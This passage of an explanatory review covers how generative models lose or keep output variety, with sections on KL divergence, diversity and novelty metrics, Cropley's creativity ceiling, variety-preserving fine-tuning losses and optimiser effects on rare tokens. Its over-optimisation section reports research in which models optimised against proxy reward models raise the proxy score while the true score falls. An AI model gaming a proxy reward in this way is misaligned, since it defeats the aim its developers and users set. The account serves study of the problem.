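# Over-optimisation and rare data in generative models: can outputs stay novel without losing quality?

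## How generative models are trained, and how typicality, novelty and quality are measured

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a computer system that learns from a large collection of examples, usually texts or images, and then produces new items of the same kind. Its output is often less varied than the examples it learned from. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review several such findings about stories, essays and simulated survey answers. They also show that some models vary more than the people they are supposed to imitate.

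Researchers who want more variety can mean different things by it. A model might match the variety of its training data, so that a style making up 1% of the data also makes up 1% of the output. It might spread its output more evenly than the data, so that the 1% style appears as often as a common one. Or it might produce something the data do not contain. A change that achieves one of these may not help with the others.

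### From prediction to post-training

For any prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, and it produces an output by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the step probabilities, which is tiny for long texts. A hundred tokens with a probability of one half each, for example, give about one in 10^30. These probabilities are therefore mainly useful for comparing texts. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. They also draw from a distribution over outputs, but the probability of a particular image is much harder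 to compute.

In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and, at every token, records a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy. Suppose the data continue a phrase with one word 70% of the time and with another word 30% of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39. The average is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data, so the target of this stage is a distribution neither narrower nor flatter than that of the data.

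The long tail makes matching hard. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word ranked r by frequency appears about 1/r as often as the most common word. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up a little over 45% of the text. The rarest 40,000 would make up 14%, and the rarest word would appear about once in 570,000 words. Facts, styles and image subjects also have long tails. A training set can therefore contain a lot of rare material in total but give the model only a few chances to learn each piece of it.

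This first stage produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't yet reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of calendar years.

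Training after pre-training is called post-training, and Lambert lists three methods for it. One of these, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training to example prompts and answers. It mostly teaches format, and the model now learns to match the distribution of the people or models that wrote the answers.

Preference tuning starts from judgements of which of two answers is better. In the classic version the developer first fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, by assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. A lead of one point then means that raters pick A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning next adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips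 the separate reward model and fits the language model to the judgements themselves. For both, the ideal result has the same form, which Skobelev and colleagues give as

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for answer y to prompt x by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a single point higher, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. A small but consistent preference can therefore leave very little probability for other answers.

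The newest method is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program runs correctly on its test cases. *SAGE* (2026) writes the usual objective as a reward of 0 or 1, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. All correct answers earn the same reward, so a model that maximised this objective exactly would keep them in their starting proportions relative to one another, and rare correct answers would stay rare compared with common ones.

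Training stages use very different amounts of data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the stages for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The branch for explicit reasoning was then trained on about 2.3 million worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 preference pairs, and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning (here without a KL penalty).

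### The two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it isn't symmetric. If p is the data distribution and q is the model's, the forward direction, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)], averages over the data. It equals the excess cross-entropy, which is the loss above that of a perfect model, so training on cross-entropy reduces it. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), swaps p and q and averages over the model's outputs. The penalty in preference tuning uses the reverse direction, with the starting model in place of the data.

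An example with two peaks shows the difference. Suppose the data are 49.5% output A, 49.5% output B and 1% a poor output in between. One model has learned to produce only A, and another produces all three equally often.

| Model | A | In-between | B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

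Forward KL is lower for the even spread, because the one-peak model assigns a probability of only 0.01 to B, which makes up half of the data. Reverse KL is lower for the one-peak model, because the even spread puts a third of its output where there is almost no data. *TMPO* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for something in the data goes to zero, whereas an output that the model never produces adds nothing to reverse KL. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

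Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, demonstrated the covering behaviour by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters. Minimising forward KL gave a wide bell that covered every cluster and the empty space between them. Minimising either of two other distance measures, neither of them reverse KL, gave a bell that covered only one cluster. The results differ only when the model cannot fit the data. A model flexible enough to copy its target exactly brings both directions of KL to zero, so reverse KL alone does not explain every case of narrowing output. In preference tuning, the reward sharpens the target, so the target itself may be narrow.

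A model can also score well on forward KL while producing mostly poor outputs. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture of a good image model and a bad one in which 99% of the output is noise. The log-likelihood of an image is at most log 100, or 4.61, lower under this mixture than under the good model alone, while the differences between models on small 32-by-32-pixel photographs can run to thousands. Low cross-entropy is therefore only weak evidence that any single output is good, though it is good evidence that the model covers its data.

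### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a training objective past the point where doing so improves what people want from the model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) traces concern about it back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960.

The standard measurement of over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In one method, best-of-n sampling, they drew n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed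 the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Using larger proxies or training them on more comparisons raised the gold score. Aouad and colleagues have since found that the safe KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the budget requires roughly squaring that number.

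Both experiments tracked reward but not variety. Over-optimisation differs from mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few kinds more than the target distribution does. A model can lose most of its variety while each answer improves. Whether that counts as over-optimisation depends on whether people wanted the variety, which they plausibly do from a story writer and mostly don't from a calculator.

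### Two meanings of "typical"

In language model research, typicality usually means how probable a text is under a base model, often averaged per token so that length doesn't dominate the score. It is a proxy for familiarity, and it matters for preference tuning if human raters tend to prefer familiar text.

Information theory uses "typical" in a different sense. Its "typical set" contains the outputs whose surprise (minus log probability) is close to the average for the distribution. Suppose a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are so many such sequences that 13% of attempts produce one. The typical set consists of sequences with about ten tails, so it excludes all heads.

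Similarly, an ordinary paragraph of text contains some words that are hard to predict, and a paragraph made only of the most likely words would be very unusual. So an output that is more "typical" in the sense of having higher probability can be less like a normal sample from the data.

### Diversity, novelty and quality

Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another, novelty is how much an output differs from the training data or from what is already known, and quality is how good a single output is. Suppose a model is asked for a hundred poems. If it returns a hundred strings of random letters, the set is diverse and each string is almost certainly new, but none is any good. If it returns a hundred copies of a famous poem it has memorised, the outputs are good but neither new nor diverse. A hundred different memorised poems would be good and diverse, but still not new.

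For short answers, the simplest measure of diversity is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same answer. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by this gives an effective number of outputs of about 2.63, which is the number of equally likely answers that would produce the same collision probability.

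Temperature, a setting applied when sampling, changes these numbers without retraining. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, this squares the three probabilities, which become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rescaling, and the effective number of outputs drops to 2.0. At T = 2, the probabilities flatten to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the effective number is 2.90. Their ranking never changes. Language models apply the same operation to each token in turn.

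Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with its target by dividing the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective outputs as the target, and a ratio below 1 means that its outputs are more spread out. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the two match, because a model that gave 0.2 to the first answer and 0.5 to the third would repeat answers as often as the target but have the frequencies wrong.

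Two long stories almost never match word for word, so counting exact duplicates is useless for measuring their diversity. The common alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network produces from each output, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Karouzos and colleagues average the cosine distance between embeddings over all pairs of outputs, which gives 0 for identical texts and values near 1 for very dissimilar ones. This average is popular, but several other measures did better in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 of them.

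Average pairwise dissimilarity has a known weakness, which is that it levels off as the number of kinds of output grows. In a large sample split evenly between two completely different kinds it is 0.5, with four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure that gives 2, 4 and 8 instead. It divides the table of similarities between all pairs of outputs by the number of outputs, then finds the table's eigenvalues, λ, which add up to one and act like the shares of separate kinds in the sample. The Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy of those shares, exp(−Σ λ log λ). Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

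The Vendi Score for three wholly unlike answers in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 2.80. A score based on squared proportions is lower, at 2.63, because squaring gives rare items less weight than entropy does. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes that weight adjustable through a number called the order. Order 2 gives 2.63, orders near zero give close to 3, the plain count of answers, and infinite order depends only on the largest share. None of these scores measures quality, and random letters would score very highly, so Friedman and Dieng want a quality measure used alongside them.

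The usual measure of novelty is the fraction of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that do not appear in the training data. This fraction tends to rise with n. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates this with letters instead of words. Against a small corpus that contains "llo" but no "y", the string "lloyd" is one-fifth new at n = 1, half new at n = 2, two-thirds new at n = 3 and wholly new at n = 4. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in reference solutions to a set of practical puzzles, where 36% of n-grams were unseen at n = 4, 60% at n = 5 and 80% at n = 6. A novelty figure therefore means little unless n is given. The measure also counts a paraphrase of an old idea as new.

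Measured novelty also depends on the reference, meaning what an output is compared with. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their maker and ideas that are new in history. It studies only the first kind, since historical novelty is nearly impossible to confirm outside problems with checkable solutions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, let the reference vary. It can be a training corpus, a body of human writing or the model's own earlier samples. (Their "long tail" consists of improbable pairs of prompt and answer, not rare words.) They point out that studies of novelty against web text report gains as models grow, while studies of diversity across a model's responses report losses. These findings can both be true because they use different references.

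Padmakumar and colleagues call the unseen fraction "originality" and define "novelty" as the harmonic mean of originality and a quality score, so a text must do reasonably well on both to score well. An originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.3 give a novelty of 0.45. Wang and colleagues multiply the two instead, which would give 0.27. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) counts a model's score only if its answers fit the prompt better than a random baseline does. The quality scores are a weak point in all of these measures. Padmakumar and colleagues took theirs from another language model, GPT-4o, whose scores had a correlation of between 0.53 and 0.62 with human ratings.

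Raising the temperature is the easiest way to increase novelty, but it also lowers quality. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reported that every change to sampling that increased novelty also decreased quality. However, it used low perplexity, or high probability under a language model, as a proxy for quality, so much of the trade-off follows from the choice of measure. The later result from Padmakumar and colleagues is more convincing because it doesn't rely on this proxy. As they raised the temperature of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2, their combined score for novelty and quality rose, then fell as the text became incoherent. The temperature at which the score began to fall differed between tasks.

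Where answers can be checked, pass@k reflects both quality and variety by measuring the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two models can have the same single-attempt accuracy of 50% but very different pass@16 scores. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and fails the rest has a pass@16 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every problem at every attempt has a pass@16 above 99.99%. However, pass@k gives no credit for a second correct solution, so a model with one method that always works scores as well as a model with ten such methods.

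## Whether next-word prediction by itself favours common output

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that next-word prediction itself limits how creative a language model can be. In a statement (University of South Australia, 2025), he put the maximum at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and described models as "capped at the level of an average human". If he is right, better data or better human ratings cannot help much, because the limit comes from how models produce text.

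### Cropley's ceiling

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets out the steps. Cropley starts from the standard definition of a creative product, which is both effective (useful or fit for its purpose) and novel. He scores each from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. He then ties both to probability. A likely next word is effective because it fits the context, and an unlikely one is novel. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits but surprises nobody, while "red wrench" is surprising but makes little sense. Cropley treats novelty as the linear inverse of effectiveness. If effectiveness is E, novelty is 1 − E, and creativity is

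C = E(1 − E).

This peaks at 0.25 when E = 0.5 and is only 0.09 when E = 0.9. Cropley places 0.25 on a scale of human creativity, at the border between everyday amateur and professional work. He supports this with studies in which AI stories and solutions rank around the 40th to 50th percentile of human ones.

The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't specific to language models. Any number between 0 and 1, multiplied by one minus itself, gives at most 0.25. A novelist's words also have probabilities in their contexts, so the same formula would cap the novelist at 0.25. Cropley exempts people, who he says can be highly effective and highly novel at once. The argument therefore depends on whether probability forces a trade-off on models but not on people. Dolan notes that the linear relation is a simplification and that the analysis assumes simple ways of choosing each word.

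Very improbable words can be effective, although many aren't. When a large number of continuations are equally good, each must have a low probability. A model that chose evenly among the US states would give each a probability of 0.02, though all fifty are fully effective answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model open a short story with "In", forced it to continue with a token from further down its ranking, and had a judge model score the finished story out of 10. The tokens ranked 10,002nd ("Eco-Station") and 35,007th ("Darth") both led to stories that scored 10. The token ranked 508th led to a story that scored 5.

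Improbability is a somewhat better measure of novelty. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in 50 passages of New Yorker fiction and 50 passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The researchers estimated improbability from the word sequences in the models' training data. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it sensible, fitting in its context and novel. Each standard deviation of improbability went with nearly double the odds that an expression was creative, which gives Cropley some support. But about 91% of the expressions in the most improbable quarter did not count as creative, and about a quarter of the creative expressions, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", were more predictable than average.

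In the same ratings, improbable expressions in the human passages fitted their context as well as probable ones did. In the OLMo passages they fitted less well, and the effect was larger in OLMo-2, the newer and bigger model. Those models' writing therefore did show the trade-off, but it can't follow from word probabilities alone, because the human writers didn't face it. In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds of an expression counting as creative were about half as high for either model as for humans. Cropley may well have been right that the models of 2025 wrote less creatively than published authors, but his formula doesn't explain why.

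The argument is weakest in its step from single words to whole works. A story in which every word had a probability of one half would get the maximum score at every word. But almost every long text is extremely improbable as a whole, so improbability doesn't distinguish novel works from dull ones. A new mathematical proof may also consist entirely of standard steps in standard wording.

Producing one word at a time also does not restrict what the whole text can be. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts, including the distribution of great novels, can be written as a product of next-word probabilities. A next-word predictor could therefore in principle represent it exactly, though training may not bring a model close to it.

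### What the training loss aims for

The training loss does not itself favour common output. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data, so a model at that minimum does not make common words any more likely than they are in the data.

Real models miss this minimum, because data are finite and training stops. Skobelev and colleagues ask in which direction they miss it. In their ratio of collision probabilities, or collision ratio (R), a value above 1 means mode collapse and a value below 1 means over-dispersion. If someone trains many models, each on a fresh sample of data, the average ratio is

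E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p),

where C(p) is the target's collision probability. Variance is how much the learned probabilities differ between training runs. Bias is the difference between the average learned probability and the true one, and the formula adds up its squares over all the possible outputs. Alignment is twice the sum of each true probability times its bias. It is positive when the errors favour outputs that are already common.

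Suppose the true probabilities of two words are 0.7 and 0.3, so that C(p) is 0.58.

| What the runs learn | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half learn 0.9 and 0.1, half learn 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| All learn 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| All learn 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the runs are right on average but still repeat too often. Collision probability depends on squares, so the overconfident runs add more repetition than the underconfident ones remove. Noise from limited data can therefore cause some mode collapse even without a tendency to favour common words. Only alignment can be negative, and when it is negative enough, as in the third row, the models' output is too varied. If an optimiser learns rare tokens more slowly than common ones, the effect is part of the bias.

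Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where q is the model. The proof is short. A collision is an event that happens, or doesn't, when someone draws two outputs. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most a quantity called their total variation distance, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, keeps that distance below the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence for two independent draws is twice that for one, which leaves √KL. Since this KL divergence is the excess cross-entropy, a model close enough to the lowest possible loss cannot be much more repetitive than the data.

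The model must be very close to the target for this guarantee to be useful, though. A target with 20 effective outputs has a collision probability of 0.05. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1, so the model's collision probability could be as high as 0.15, equivalent to only about 6.7 effective outputs. Guaranteeing at least 18 would require a KL divergence of about 0.00003. Long texts make this harder because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound then allows an error of 1, the largest possible. The theorem therefore usually guarantees nothing for a story or a computer program. However, the bound is a worst case, so actual errors can be much smaller.

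### Three experiments on the collision ratio

In the first experiment, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages whose true next-token probabilities they could calculate. For each language, they trained 10,000 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. For one language, the models started from random weights, with probabilities spread widely over the vocabulary. After training, these models spread probability too widely at the smallest sample sizes and were too repetitive at most of the others.

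For the other language, the models first learned to favour 32 of its most common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, repetition was about 4.5 times as frequent in their output as in the language itself. The early preference for common tokens does not explain this excess, because alignment was negative at that point and variance alone was larger than the whole excess. At the intermediate sizes where alignment was positive, it accounted for at most 31% of the excess.

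The second experiment used real people's survey answers as the target. The answers came from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the international World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by details such as age, sex, region and education, and asked for one of several lettered answers. The four models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, had between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

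Before fine-tuning, three of them had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on every survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. Fine-tuning on a little data raised its median to as much as 2.22, on the General Social Survey, before more data brought it back towards 1. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1, and with all the data they ended between 0.99 and 1.02.

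The frequencies could still be wrong at a ratio of 1, but they improved too. The median share of probability on the wrong answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The main limitation is that the same questions appeared in training and testing, so the experiment shows that models can learn how opinions on a question vary, but not that they can predict this for a question they haven't seen.

The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Since two programs rarely match exactly, Skobelev and colleagues compared their structure by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. These are the median ratios on the same problems before and after fine-tuning:

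| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Two models started out too varied and two too repetitive, and all four moved closer to 1, the first only slightly. The comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax. For Qwen3.5-4B, the valid share rose from 13.5% to 89.7%, so its two figures cover very different shares of its output. The measure also doesn't account for whether a program solves the problem, so it can't show that variety and quality improved together.

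I think the surveys are the strongest evidence here that cross-entropy training doesn't inevitably narrow output.

 The starting ratios reveal less about next-word prediction, because all four models had already been through instruction tuning.

### Miscalibrated token probabilities

Models in everyday use often narrow their output. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, asked for a random city, repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile". Across 14 language models, they trace such failures to two faults in the next-token probabilities. The first is a fault of order, in which the model ranks some valid tokens below invalid ones, so any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must either lose valid options or admit invalid ones. The second is a fault of shape, in which a few valid tokens get nearly all the probability, leaving very little for the other valid tokens.

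Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for the second fault. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 0.905, nine others have 0.01 each, and 50,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 0.005 equally. At a temperature of 2, each invalid token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that together they have about 90% of the probability.

To estimate how much variety is lost when a model ranks tokens badly, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the model to tokens already labelled valid for the first two tokens of each answer. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40. The best ordinary cutoff rule reached 0.33, and sampling without a cutoff reached 0.25, with each tuned to keep at least 80% of outputs valid. The spread between runs was large, and the labels came from a judge model that agreed with people about 81% of the time.

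Small losses also compound. Banayeeanzade and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. They prove that, in this model, near-perfect validity at least halves the effective share of valid outputs at every point where the text could branch, so ten such points would leave less than a thousandth of that share.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' standard is stricter than matching the data, however, because it treats all valid answers as equally desirable. This is right for random digits, but if people writing about cities mention Paris more often than Valparaíso, a model that matched their writing would fail the test. The results therefore don't show that training with cross-entropy fails to match the data distribution, and the paper leaves open which stage of training causes the faults.

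### Changing the fine-tuning loss

Several groups have altered cross-entropy to protect variety during supervised fine-tuning, where data are scarcer than in pre-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from the effect of one training step. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one in the data. Cross-entropy raises the third token's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. It penalises every alternative, however sensible, and continues to do so until the third token has all the probability.

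Their method, GEM, calculates the training step from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. In its simplest form, only the model's top choice loses score, and the push ends once the correct token ranks first. In the general form, the push fades gradually. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has 0.1, the push has a strength of 0.1 under cross-entropy and about 0.012 under GEM with a sharpening setting of 0.5. When Li and colleagues drew repeated samples from Llama-3.1-8B, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points in chat and 8 in code generation.

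Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, later proved that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy on temperature-scaled probabilities. Perfect training with GEM would therefore produce output that is more evenly spread than the data. With a setting of 0.5, data split 70% to 30% would lead to output split about 60% to 40%. An ordinary model sampled at a higher temperature would ideally produce the same output, but they point out that fine-tuning stops well before reaching this ideal, so the two methods give different models in practice.

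Encouraging variety at every token can do harm, because some tokens have only one right value. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that during fine-tuning on fixed examples, a model cannot check whether extra randomness leads to valid reasoning or just adds noise.

*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore adds a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the correct token's probability, only at positions where the model's top few choices leave plenty of probability for other tokens. In the paper's best setting, this is about 30% of positions. The penalty alone would pull p towards one half, but the combined loss still falls all the way to p = 1. The penalty weakens the push towards 1, reducing the slope of the loss at p = 0.9 from 1.11 to 0.31.

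On competition maths problems, SED-SFT lowered Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording between answers, from 43.1 to 35.6, which means the answers were more varied. Accuracy was slightly worse than with cross-entropy straight after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it was better by 2.06 points for a Llama model and 1.20 for a Qwen model. Variety alone doesn't explain this gain, since GEM also produced more varied answers than cross-entropy but ended up less accurate after reinforcement learning. The gain also depended on settings, as applying the penalty to half of the positions instead of 30% reduced it to 0.08 points for the Llama model.

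Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives more weight to examples the model predicts badly. With a typical focal setting of 2, a token has a weight of 0.03 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 1.22 if the probability is 0.1. Rare patterns in the fine-tuning data therefore count for more. But unlike cross-entropy, TOFU doesn't guarantee that a model with the lowest loss matches the data.

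They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and tested them on story continuations and short prompts. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 5. The averages over the six models are:

| Training loss | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Prompts: Self-BLEU | Prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.9 | 3.38 | 16.1 | 3.57 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.57 | 43.6 | 4.13 |
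| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.50 | 27.8 | 4.03 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.38 | 25.9 | 3.98 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.40 | 20.9 | 3.95 |

TOFU roughly halved the overlap between answers compared with cross-entropy, and its quality score was less than 0.2 points lower. That is a good trade-off for many uses. The judge rated coherence, consistency and fluency, so the scores don't measure whether the stories were interesting.

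In maths the loss of quality was sometimes larger. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. With TOFU, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 88.0% of them at least once in several attempts, up from 81.7%, but its average success rate on a single attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

The increase in overlap under cross-entropy is compatible with the survey results because the two comparisons have different baselines. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare a fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, while Skobelev and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the people it should imitate. If the fine-tuning answers vary little, a model that learns to match them perfectly will lose variety.

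### Matching the data and going beyond it

Suppose one in a thousand of the stories people write is excellent. A model that matched the distribution of human stories would write an excellent one about once in a thousand attempts, and it would usually be a new text, not a copy. Such a model is therefore not strictly limited to amateur quality, but it is little use to someone who wants one good story. A flatter distribution would contain more unusual stories, including bad ones, because flattening makes rare stories more likely regardless of their quality.

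Ideas that are very unlikely given the training data are a further problem. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) accepts that models can produce valuable work with a weak form of novelty, but argues that generating text word by word seems to rule out "transformational" creativity, which changes the rules of a field. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) makes a more testable case against next-token training, focusing on creativity that combines known things in new ways. It proposes training on several tokens at once, so that the model learns high-level features of a text as well as what tends to come next.

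## How the choice of optimiser affects the learning of rare tokens

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the frequencies in its data, but whether training reaches that point also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the model's weights. For each batch of text, the software computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which cross-entropy changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers cross-entropy, in proportion to the size of its gradient. When the batches are small and random, this is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most large models use Adam instead, which also accounts for the recent size of each weight's gradients.

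### Heavy-tailed class imbalance

Research on optimisers and rare tokens largely grew out of the question of why Adam's speed advantage over gradient descent is larger on language than on other tasks. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attributed this mainly to the long tail of rare tokens, which gradient descent learns slowly and which together make up a large part of the text. If rare tokens made up only 1% of the text, learning them slowly would barely affect the average loss.

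In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model was trained with either SGD or Adam on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tokens were sorted by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

A simplified model explains the difference. Suppose each token has its own weight, and the token's frequency π multiplies that weight's gradient. After t steps of size α, gradient descent leaves a fraction (1 − απ)^t of the original error. Training becomes unstable if the step size is far above 1/π for the most common token. With a step size of 1/π for that token, a token 1,000 times rarer still has 37% of its error after 1,000 steps, and a token 10,000 times rarer has 90%. Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, moves every weight by the same fixed amount at each step, so a token's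 frequency doesn't affect how fast its error shrinks.

Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect with images. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, which has about 5,000 images per digit. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data. The problem remained when every step used all the data, so it doesn't come from small batches that miss rare classes.

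Imbalance explains only part of Adam's lead, and Kunstner and colleagues did not claim otherwise. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) found that Adam kept its lead on human DNA, where the vocabulary had five tokens of nearly equal frequency. They also found that SGD could do better than Adam on a set of images with about 19,000 unevenly distributed labels. Small batches favoured SGD in every setting. The shape of the tail matters too. According to *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), sign descent copes better than gradient descent with large vocabularies under Zipf's law, but worse if frequencies fall off faster.

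### Pushes up and pushes down

Learning rare tokens quickly is different from learning the right probabilities for them. Kar (2026) argues in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that Adam can settle at the wrong probabilities, however long training continues.

Training with cross-entropy lowers the score, or logit, of each absent token in proportion to its probability, so a rare token gets a tiny push down at most steps. When it does appear, it gets a large push up, equal to one minus its probability.

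Suppose a token appears once every 100 steps, with one token per batch. If the model gives it the correct probability of 0.01, gradient descent applies 99 downward pushes of 0.01 and one upward push of 0.99, which cancel exactly. At a lower probability, the upward push would be larger than the downward pushes combined, and at a higher probability it would be smaller, so gradient descent settles at the true frequency.

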